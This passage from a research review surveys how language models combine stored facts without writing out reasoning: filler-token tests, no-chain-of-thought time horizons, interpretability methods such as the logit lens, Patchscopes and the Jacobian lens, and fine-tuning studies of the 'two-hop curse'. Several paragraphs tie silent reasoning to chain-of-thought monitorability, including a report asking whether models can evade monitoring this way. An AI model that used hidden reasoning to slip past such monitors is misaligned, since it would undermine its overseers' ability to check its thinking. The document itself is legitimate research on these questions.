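This is odd, because the numbers from 1 to 300 contain nothing about Tesla or radon. But they give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. The model could, for instance, look up the same fact at several positions, or keep several candidates available until a later layer uses one. Filler can't return intermediate results to the first layer, as a chain of thought does, because it is the same whatever the model has worked out. When the question is repeated, the model can also use the whole question while processing the second copy of "the age at which Tesla died". Greenblatt didn't test which of these explanations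 is right.

Filler complicates the meaning of "without written steps" because, even when a model writes no intermediate answer, the amount of computation it does before answering may differ between a short question and a prompt that includes a long document.

#### Where the difficulty lies

Greenblatt ran two further sets of questions that help show where models fail. In one, models had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Leonhard Euler died. A model can recall both numbers at the same time, because neither depends on the other. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right with the question repeated five times, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% with filler. The other set asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum. This adds one easy lookup, which can't start until the model has the sum. Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini to 36.0%. The two sets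 use slightly different facts, but the difference is hardly enough to explain such a large drop.

In January 2023, the alignment researcher Leo Gao hypothesised that models would still struggle with such questions without a chain of thought, and he set up prediction markets on two examples. Opus 4.5 and Gemini both answered the uranium question correctly in all 128 attempts. A harder question asked about the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

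In the other set, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of facts in the prompt for every hop, such as a list of physics laureates by year, so that it only had to match entries. With repeats, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 can therefore follow a chain of several lookups in its hidden states, but it has trouble when it must also recall each fact from its weights.

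#### The doubt about Gemini

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. To make it answer immediately, Greenblatt supplied the beginning of its reply, and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it. Greenblatt used the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Gemini may sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text, which would make its scores too high.

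Greenblatt put the chance that Gemini's results are a large overestimate at slightly under 10%. Opus 4.5 answered nearly everything when it could write out its steps, so hidden reasoning should have made four-hop questions easy, but Gemini stayed near chance on them. Greenblatt also limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit made little difference. The unusual set-up could even have lowered Gemini's scores. Still, the table's best result has the least certain method, so Opus 4's 31% is safer evidence that models can combine facts without writing steps.

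### Models released in 2026

GPT-6 Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a collection of hand-picked multi-hop questions answered without a chain of thought. Astra was good at some, passable at others and bad at the rest. Sol was bad at all of them, so the results show that Astra has improved but are little help in estimating how often it would succeed on an ordinary sample.

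*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports broader results without chain of thought (CoT). On n-hop lookup, with chains of up to ten hops, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%. The task appears to supply the links in the prompt, as Greenblatt's tables did, so the perfect score reflects Astra's ability to follow a chain, not to recall its facts. Still, ten hops is far more than the four at which Opus 4.5 had started to make mistakes. Astra's largest gains came on tasks like this one, where each step depends on the one before.

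The post's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a model gets tasks of that length right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated GPT-5.5's time horizon without a chain of thought at about 3 minutes and found that the figure had been doubling roughly every year. On that trend, models would reach about 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates Astra's at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

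The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The fitted horizon was 150 minutes on the short-answer tasks alone. It fell to about 19 minutes when ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks were added, with Astra assumed to score zero on all of them. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some tasks of that length, so the lower figure depends heavily on the assumption.

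The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same ability using only mathematics. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Astra, without writing out any steps, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

Time horizons and competition problems show that a model can silently carry out a much longer series of dependent steps than was possible a year earlier. Too few silent steps is one plausible reason for the failures on four-hop questions. But neither measures how well a model combines stored facts, because a mathematics problem states most of what the solver needs, whereas in a two-hop question the model must recall the bridge from memory.

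OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with certain changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, meaning better text prediction before any later training. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers more than once in a single pass. If a bridge entity emerged too late for the layers holding the next fact, such a model could use it when those layers run again. If the reports are right, Astra's success would be weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, including all the small open models in the editing experiments.

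### What a score leaves open

Even with every shortcut removed, a correct answer shows that the model combined the facts but not how. The model may have identified the bridge entity in one layer and looked up the next fact in a later one, as the standard account holds. It may instead have found many candidate answers at once and selected the one that fitted both parts of the question. These two routes could respond differently to an edit, but accuracy can't distinguish them. A wrong answer also has several possible explanations, because the model may never have identified the bridge entity, may have identified it too late, or may have represented it in a way that the second hop couldn't use. Experiments on hidden states can separate some of these cases.

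Tests on natural facts also can't fully rule out that a model has seen the two ends of a chain linked somewhere unexpected in its training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) judged the earlier evidence inconclusive for similar reasons and tested invented facts instead, with less encouraging results.

SOCRATES and Greenblatt's questions measure whether a model can combine facts when it has no shortcut available, but not what it does when it has both a chain and a shortcut, as it usually does with well-known facts. A model might be able to go from a song to its performer to the performer's spouse, and still answer "Yoko Ono" after a successful edit to the performer of "Imagine", because it has seen her name beside the song's title so many times.

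## Reading and swapping the intermediate entity inside a model

Researchers look for a representation of John Lennon in a model's hidden states to find out whether the model identified him before it answered "Yoko Ono". If they find one, they can replace it with a representation of someone else and see whether the answer changes. The second step matters because a model may represent information that it doesn't use to answer.

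### Measuring recall with the logit lens

A transformer scores the possible next tokens by multiplying its last hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U. The logit lens applies the same multiplication to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as though the network ended there, and produces a ranked list of tokens. If "John" ranks near the top when the lens is applied at the last token of "the performer of Imagine", the model has probably begun to identify Lennon.

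In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens on three LLaMA 2 models, with 45,595 two-hop prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother, Lula. The researchers took the hidden state x at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and calculated a recall score, the log probability that the logit lens assigns to the first token of the singer's name:

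recall(x) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) W_U), read off at the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

They then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", which Wonder didn't sing. If the model works out who the singer is, the score for Stevie Wonder should be higher in the prompt about "Superstition". At the best layer, this happened for 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they changed the relation instead of the song, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the figures were 63% and 76%.

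To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues compared the model's output probabilities for the two-hop prompt with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The two sets should be similar if the model uses Wonder to find the answer. They then nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the recall score and checked whether the two sets became more alike. They did in 64% of prompts for the smallest model, 65% for the middle one and 61% for the largest, again compared with 50% by chance. So the larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using his identity to find the answer.

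For the smallest model, both tests succeeded on 46% of prompts. Chance would give 25%, but that comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. If the first test succeeds 71% of the time and the second 64%, we would expect both to succeed on about 45% of prompts even if their results were independent.

The tests count any increase, however small, so a figure of 71% doesn't mean that the model identified the singer in 71% of prompts. The weaker second-hop result may be partly due to the method. The nudge affected one layer and one position, and followed a direction defined by a single token of the name, but later layers may read the singer's identity from a different direction. Yang and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a possible lower bound.

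The averages also combine very different kinds of question. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a certain national anthem, the largest model passed the first test every time and the second 82% of the time. As in SOCRATES, results were best for questions with a country as the bridge entity.

### The path of a two-hop query

The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, where hidden states are not yet in the form that the unembedding matrix decodes. Biran and colleagues instead use Patchscopes, which has the model itself describe a hidden state in words. They run the query about "Imagine" and copy the hidden state at one token and layer. They then run a second prompt, which gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with the placeholder "x". In this run, they replace the hidden state of "x" with the copied one. If the model continues with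 "John Lennon" and a description of him, the copied state encoded Lennon.

Biran and colleagues applied this at the end of "the performer of Imagine", where the description of the bridge entity is complete, and at the final "is", where the model has to produce its answer. To remove shortcuts, they dropped any query that the model still answered correctly without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They compared queries that the model got right with queries that it got wrong although it knew both facts.

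They also used attention knockout to study how information moves from one position to the other. This method stops the last token from attending to the end of the description over seven consecutive layers. If the output changes, the last token was getting important information from that position in those layers. The table gives the average layer at which each stage first appeared in LLaMA 3 8B.

| Stage | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
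|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at the end of its description | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information moving to the last token | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Final answer readable at the last token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model answered correctly, it first identified Lennon, then passed information about him to the last token and found Yoko Ono there, as expected. The title *Hopping Too Late* refers to the failures, where Lennon became readable three layers later than in the correct answers. On average, information had already started moving to the last token before that, so the last token may have received material about the song that didn't yet include its performer. The averages don't all come from the same queries, though, so any particular query may not follow this order.

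The model was as likely to find the bridge entity when its final answer was wrong as when it was correct. Patchscopes recovered the entity from the end of the description in 46% of cases in both groups, so the difference there was in timing. The final answer was readable in 74% of the correct cases and 40% of the wrong ones.

Late identification of the bridge entity can't fully explain the failures, because in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes. The order of the stages is more consistent. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar order in a controlled training experiment, where the bridge entity is readable by layer 5 and the answer emerges afterwards.

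### Why it matters which layer holds a fact

Suppose a model stores Lennon's marriage to Yoko Ono in layer 6. If someone asks where John Lennon's spouse was born, the question names Lennon, so the model can retrieve Ono in layer 6 and look up her birthplace in later layers. If the question is instead about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the model may not identify Lennon until layer 9, which is too late to retrieve Ono unless a later layer also stores the marriage. A model could therefore know two facts but be unable to combine them because the one it needs second is stored in too early a layer.

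It also implies that writing a new fact into one early layer should make that fact available for the first hop of a question more often than for the second. This fits the pattern that He and colleagues found.

Biran and colleagues tested the argument with back-patching. They copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, then let the model continue from there. A state that encodes Lennon then passes through the intervening layers again. If those layers store the fact about whom he married, some queries that failed before should now succeed.

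In LLaMA 3 8B, back-patching repaired 39% of the failures when applied at the end of the description and 47% when applied at the last token. Across six models and both positions, the repair rate ranged from 32% to 66%.

These rates depend on choosing the best layers after seeing the results. Biran and colleagues counted a query as repaired if any combination of a later source layer and an earlier target layer gave the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations. Someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which combination to trust. With so many attempts, some repairs may also be due to chance.

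However, luck wouldn't easily explain where the repairs occurred. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at the end of the description worked best with states from the lower layers, where the model normally identifies the bridge entity. It never worked when the researchers put the state back near the top of the network, where too few layers remained to finish answering the question. Back-patching is therefore reasonable evidence that many failed queries needed more layers, or different ones, although the true share of such queries is probably below the published maximum.

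### Replacing Texas with California

Patchscopes can show that a hidden state contains information about Lennon, but not which parts of the network use that information. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace this kind of use in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on a single prompt, and how they led to the output.

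Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activated features for saying "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but had little effect on the Texas features. They changed the answer to "Sacramento" by replacing the Texas features with California features, which they took from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they replaced Texas with places that aren't US states, they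 sometimes had to inject the new features more strongly to change the answer.

However, the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. A model can combine facts and recall a memorised link at the same time, and both can add to the score of the same answer. The swap was strong enough to override the shortcut, but the researchers controlled how strong the swap was. An edit to the weights might produce a much weaker signal for the new state, and the shortcut could then determine the answer.

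The Dallas prompt is also a single, hand-picked example. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. These cases show that two-hop reasoning occurs inside a production model, but not how often it occurs.

### Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens

Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, repeated this kind of swap over many prompts and counted the failures. It used a new tool, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the hidden state h at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final layer's hidden state at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions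 and over 1,000 prompts, and used the average to translate a hidden state into words:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The Jacobian corrects for differences in how earlier layers represent concepts. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one question. For example, in a question about capitals, a stronger representation of France makes the model more likely to say "Paris", but across unrelated texts its most consistent effect should be to make "France" more likely.

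The lens gives each token its own direction in the space of hidden states. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers measured how strongly the hidden state pointed in each word's direction and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

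Across 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the intermediate concept changed the model's first choice to the answer matching the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

#### Was the bridge entity really an intermediate step?

A swap could change the answer even if the model doesn't derive the answer from the intermediate entity. The direction for "spider" might already partly encode "8", so that swapping the animals also swaps the answers. Or the model might represent Frenchness in general, which produces "France" when a question asks for a country and "Paris" when it asks for a capital, without the model needing to identify the country first.

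In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. If either explanation were right, the two swaps should take effect at about the same depth. The model therefore seems to use the intermediate concept before it has worked out the answer.

The order is particularly clear in arithmetic. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in that order through the layers of Opus 4.5. Patching confirmed that each value influenced the result at about the depth where the lens found it.

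The researchers also checked whether the lens had merely found one of many places where the model keeps the same information. For 90 two-hop prompts, they built a separate representation of each bridge entity by averaging hidden states from other prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part that the lens directions accounted for and a remainder. The first part made up only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the lens directions from changing in response, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

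Deleting the ten most active of these directions over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions or judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. A model evidently depends less on holding an intermediate result internally once it has written that result down.

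Other uses of the same information do not depend on the lens directions. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Gabriel García Márquez. After a swap from Spanish to French, it named Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish with or without the swap. Similarly, if a model has a well-practised shortcut from a song to the performer's spouse, swapping the performer might not change its answer.

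#### When swaps fail

In another test, the researchers applied the same swap to several questions about the same thing. For example, exchanging France for China should change the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. The trials covered countries, months, animals and number words. The swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled their strength.

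Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens beforehand. Countries worked best and number words worst, which resembles the gap between countries and years in SOCRATES. But number words may have failed either because the model handles numbers by some other route or because it represents them in directions that don't match their tokens.

The lens is also limited because it has a direction for each token, and many entities have names longer than one token. "France" is a single token in these tests, but "John Lennon" would normally take at least two. Many of the people and organisations in MQuAKE therefore have no single direction to swap. The study proposes ways to handle longer names but notes that they can probably be improved.

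#### An independent replication

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The swap worked on 52% of two-hop prompts, although the unaltered model answered only 63% of them correctly. On the test with 192 trials, the swap worked in 42%, almost the same rate as in the original experiment. As a control, they deleted the direction of an unrelated word, which never changed a correct answer.

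Other findings didn't carry over. The original study reported that Claude models could often name a concept that researchers had injected into their hidden states, but Qwen could not. This matters more for claims about introspection than for two-hop questions. Wang and Reid point out that the Jacobian lens finds concepts through their influence on the output, so it can miss one that the model holds but isn't currently using. A bridge entity may therefore still be present after a failed question, even if researchers can't find it.

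Wang and Reid also tested two looped models. One of them, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times. Changing the concept during the second loop alone worked in 21% of trials, while changing it in every loop from the second onwards worked in 38%. When the single-loop change failed, the new answer typically rose to seventh place by the end of that loop and then fell to 44th, while the old answer returned to first. Later loops had recomputed the original concept from the question. A failed swap therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use the bridge entity.

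The other looped model, Huginn-0125, incorrectly answered the euro when asked which currency the "boot-shaped country" used before 2002. Its hidden states barely represented Italy, the bridge entity, and it seems to have relied on the association between 2002, currency and the euro. Ouro, which correctly answered "the Italian lira", represented Italy more strongly with each loop.

The swaps give a reason to reconsider the weak second-hop results from LLaMA 2. Yang and colleagues' nudge followed a direction from the logit lens, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes as largely unsuitable for interventions. The newer models are also much more capable, so the better tool can't explain the whole difference in results. Still, the small effect of the 2024 nudge is poor evidence that models rarely use the bridge entity.

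### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute the idea that models work through the hops in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and LLaMA 3 8B on MQuAKE questions of up to four hops, keeping those the model answered correctly and for which it knew every fact in the chain. On four-hop questions, LLaMA 3 8B's final answer first became readable at layer 4.24 on average, at the last token. The first bridge entity became readable later, at layer 5.61, at the end of the subject's name. A model that finds each entity from the previous one couldn't produce them in that order.

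The average order for two-hop questions was the usual one, with the bridge at layer 4.61 and the answer at 10.11. But the average conceals many exceptions, which became more common as the chains got longer:

| Length of chain | LLaMA 3 8B questions with both entities readable | Answer readable before the first bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 258 | 37% |
| 3 hops | 185 | 46% |
| 4 hops | 116 | 70% |

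Liu and colleagues propose a "recall-and-extract" account. Early MLP layers recall many facts that the question's wording makes likely, including possible final answers. Later attention layers then select from these. The last token can therefore hold a plausible answer, which Liu and colleagues compare to an intuition, before the model has identified any bridge entity. The model gets a question wrong if the early layers don't recall the right candidates or the later layers don't select the right one.

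This would also change how to interpret back-patching. Putting a late hidden state into an early layer may strengthen an answer that the model had already partly recalled, instead of giving the model a second chance to retrieve the right fact about the bridge entity. This is quite plausible for patches at the last token, because Patchscopes could already read the right answer there in 40% of LLaMA 3 8B's failures. It is less plausible for patches at the end of the description, where the state would mainly contain the bridge entity.

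#### Do the two accounts conflict?

Some of the early answers are probably noise. Patchscopes tends to generate common names when it decodes a shallow layer, and many MQuAKE answers are countries or cities. A single chance match is enough to set the "earliest" layer for a question. Liu and colleagues tried to remove chance matches by discarding the 90% of outputs that least resembled the question. The four-hop inversion remained, but one version of the filter shrank the gap from 1.37 layers to 0.17.

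The averages also show a weaker effect than the title suggests. Without the filters, the answer preceded the first bridge entity on average in only one of the six combinations of model and chain length, LLaMA 3 8B on four hops.

More importantly, Biran and colleagues removed queries that their models could answer with part of the chain missing, while Liu and colleagues kept every question whose facts the model knew. LLaMA 3 8B answered 41% of Liu's questions correctly at both three and four hops. Much stronger models scored near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions, which had no shortcuts, so LLaMA 3 8B is unlikely to have combined four facts. It more likely recognised or guessed many of the answers, in which case there is no reason to expect the bridge entities to come first.

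An answer can also be readable in a model's activations without having much influence on its output. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the subject, copying individual activations from the disrupted run into a normal one, and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. Disrupting the early layers at the last few tokens lowered that probability more than disrupting the subject did in GPT-J, but much less in LLaMA 3 8B, where the inversion was clearest. The early answers in LLaMA 3 8B therefore seem to have been mostly a by-product.

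Still, an inversion in 37% of two-hop questions is too common to ignore, even allowing for noise. The earlier study by Biran and colleagues contains a hint of the same inversion. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the answer became readable at the last token at layer 13.5 on average, and the bridge entity at layer 14.3. The model may be able to use information about Lennon at the last token before Patchscopes can decode his name there.

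The two accounts are compatible if a model can use several routes at once, and Liu and colleagues' own formula allows for this. In simplified form, the probability of an answer is

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × P(answer | chain) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other routes

The first term covers answers that the model reaches one hop at a time, and the second covers answers that it recalls directly from the question. Biran and colleagues mostly saw hop-by-hop answers because they filtered out many of the direct ones, while Liu and colleagues kept the direct answers and saw a mixture. The graph for the Dallas prompt contained both routes, and the successful swaps show that the hop-by-hop route is often strong enough to determine the answer.

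The formula also shows how a memorised link could outweigh a successful edit. Suppose after the Cobain edit, the chain has a weight of 0.3 and always leads to Courtney Love, while the direct route has a weight of 0.5 and always leads to Yoko Ono. The model would still answer "Yoko Ono". The real weights are unknown and surely vary between questions. Estimating them after an edit requires patching the edited model.

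## Adding unfamiliar facts by fine-tuning

Researchers can teach a model facts about invented people, which helps because they can't be sure of finding every memorised link behind a set of real questions. The model can't have seen the invented facts in its original training, so the direct route in Liu and colleagues' formula should have no weight. If the model answers correctly more often than chance, it must be combining the facts. An invented fact also has no older version, so interference from an old answer can't explain a failure.

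### Invented couples

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains about married couples and birthplaces. They chose single-token names, so many look like ordinary English words. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The two-hop question is which city Russ's spouse was born in.

For 450 of the chains, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written steps. These examples gave the models a chance to learn to answer such questions directly. For the other 243 chains, the training data contained only the two facts, in separate examples, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They worded every question and answer in 30 ways so that the models would learn the facts rather than particular sentences, which made 68,580 training examples in total.

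The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly. On the held-out two-hop questions, they did well when they wrote out their steps but scored at chance when they had to answer directly.

Accuracy could miss a slight tendency towards the right city, so the researchers also measured the loss, which is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. For the two open models, the loss on the correct city was almost the same as the loss on a city picked at random from the other test questions. The models apparently had no tendency towards the right city when asked where Russ's spouse was born, although they could answer separate questions about who she was and where she was born.

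Balesni and colleagues use the term "two-hop curse" for this complete failure to combine separately learned facts without written steps. The name echoes the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically learn that B is A.

When the researchers left the 450 demonstrations with written steps out of the training, the models still recalled the single facts but did much worse at linking them in writing. When the models answered directly, without written steps, their accuracy stayed at chance whichever demonstrations the training included.

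### Storing the facts in the right order

Storing the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage could explain some failures, but it shouldn't cause every question to fail. If fine-tuning put each fact in a random layer, the marriage would come before the birthplace in about half of the chains, and the model should answer about half of the questions correctly.

Storing duplicate copies of facts would raise that figure. If a model stored each fact in two random layers, the order would be unusable only when both copies of the birthplace came before both copies of the marriage, which would happen in one chain out of six. Balesni and colleagues therefore treat 50% as a lower bound.

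The argument assumes that fine-tuning stores each fact in random layers. Fine-tuning might instead store every birthplace in earlier layers than every marriage, or store all the facts in the same few layers, and then the order could be wrong in nearly every chain. To test this, the researchers trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and then all the layers on two-hop questions. They went through the three stages twice to limit forgetting.

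The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, and the last stage could rearrange what the earlier ones had stored. The test is therefore imperfect, but if a wrong order were the main obstacle, staged training should have produced a much larger improvement.

### Rewarding the model for identifying the spouse

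Balesni and colleagues also tried to make the model represent the bridge entity. They added a second term to the training loss:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and c is the weight of the added term, L_aux. L_aux is low when the hidden state at the end of the bridge entity's description, such as "Russ's spouse", represents Hay. The researchers applied it in layer 10 of Llama's 32 layers. One version trained the model to produce a hidden state that the logit lens decodes as "Hay". Another trained it to produce a state similar to the input embedding of "Hay".

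Neither version improved direct answers. L_aux fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on the test questions, so the model had memorised which state to produce for each couple in the demonstrations without learning to identify spouses in general. Because the model never reliably represented the spouse in the test questions, the experiment can't show whether representing Hay would have led it to Showing. The added term also rewarded the model only for identifying Hay, not for using her to look up a birthplace.

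Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents Hay differently when she is the answer than when she is the subject. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to produce the word "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to that word. The internal state that produces "Hay" need not resemble the one that retrieves her birthplace. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads "Hay" as input.

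### Putting both facts in one document or prompt

Llama 3 8B did better when the two facts about a couple always appeared together in training, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." It then answered some of the held-out questions directly. It also answered some without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts about that couple and ten other couples, in random order.

The result with shared documents is weaker than it looks. Balesni and colleagues point out that "Showing" comes shortly after "Russ" in the training text, so the model can learn to go from one to the other without using Hay. Invented facts were meant to prevent this kind of shortcut.

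The researchers also put other material between the two sentences. Details about Russ and Hay, such as their heights and their love of climbing, made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, though it stayed above chance. However, a model could be right a quarter of the time by remembering only which four cities appeared in Russ's document and guessing among them. With ten other couples in between, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss stayed slightly better than random.

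When the prompt supplies both facts, the model doesn't have to recall them from its weights. Recall was also the harder part for Claude Opus 4.5 in Greenblatt's tests.

### One invented fact and one familiar one

A later, retitled version of the paper added an experiment that pairs an invented fact with a real one. The design comes from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). In that study, models fine-tuned on the statement that John Doe lives in Tokyo could correctly give Japanese as the language people speak in his city.

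For the new experiment, the researchers wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts, each fact linking an invented person to something real. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one set at a time, without any two-hop examples, and then asked it about properties of the real things, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. To answer that question, the model had to recall from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala.

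The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions directly, compared with almost none when both facts were invented. It couldn't properly answer a question without knowing the real fact, so its success rate was about 30% on the questions where it knew that fact. Shi reran the benchmark and got 17% with the same model and 11% with Qwen2.5-7B.

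The model's loss was clearly lower on the correct answers than on answers shuffled between questions in the same set, so it had connected particular people with the right answers and wasn't merely guessing well-known programmers. The model could not have learned a direct link between Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and Martin Odersky from any document.

#### How the conclusion changed

The first version of the paper concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine facts without written steps. It already included the experiments with shared documents and prompts, but interpreted them as showing that models can combine only facts that people have put side by side.

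Balesni and colleagues also tested nine leading models on questions about real facts, which Biran and colleagues had compiled. When the models answered directly, they failed completely on more than half of the question categories, even though they knew the separate facts. Balesni and colleagues suggested that the successes came from facts that had appeared together in the original training data.

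The experiment with real and invented facts contradicts that reading, because the model combined two facts that had never appeared together. In the later version, the researchers therefore conclude that models can do latent two-hop reasoning, and that facts from the same document are just easier to combine. The complete failure occurs when the model has learned both facts separately through fine-tuning. The researchers also warn that experiments with invented facts can understate what models can do, while real questions with shortcuts can overstate it.

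The researchers found the new result surprising and left its explanation to future work, but their idea about mismatched representations suggests one. Scala appears in a great deal of text, sometimes as an answer and sometimes as a subject, so the original training may have linked the two representations. Hay appears in only one fact as an answer and one as a subject. If this is right, fine-tuning can attach Nadia to an existing representation of Scala that already works in the second hop.

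The experiment covers only chains that start with the invented fact. A new fact in second place could behave differently, particularly since Feng and colleagues found that models can learn facts in early or late layers, and that learning in early layers leads to different kinds of generalisation than learning in late ones.

Pairing an invented fact with a real one is more relevant to editing, because edits such as the Cobain one also link a subject to a well-known person. The complete failure with Russ and Hay is therefore too pessimistic a guide to such edits, although a 20% success rate is still unreliable.

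### Real facts that the model doesn't know

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, used real but obscure facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. Before fine-tuning, the models answered only 4% to 6% of single-fact questions. One two-hop question is which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryos. The answer is mecasermin, which targets IGFBP3, a gene expressed in embryos.

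Dai and colleagues taught 1,000 facts at once to six models with between one and eight billion parameters. The models then recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the two-hop questions. The researchers call this difference the knowing–using gap.

Larger models had much the same problem. The number of facts also mattered little once there were at least 100, with accuracy between 8% and 18% for up to 10,000 facts.

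A second type of question produced a much smaller gap. An example is which gene or protein carries both of two drugs, asked after the model had learned each drug's carrier separately. The models got 77% to 98% of these questions right. As with second-hop edits, the model can succeed by repeating a name it has just learned to give.

It isn't clear why these models scored above zero on the chains while Balesni and colleagues' models scored at chance. The models may already have had some representation of many of these genes and drugs, even if not of the facts about them. Some of the questions also have several correct answers, which makes a correct guess more likely.

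#### The delay before a fact becomes usable

Dai and colleagues measured how long a model must be fine-tuned on facts before it can use them. For each question, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on only the facts needed to answer it. They tested each copy after each of 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. They counted a copy as able to use the facts from the first epoch at which it answered the two-hop question correctly ten times in a row.

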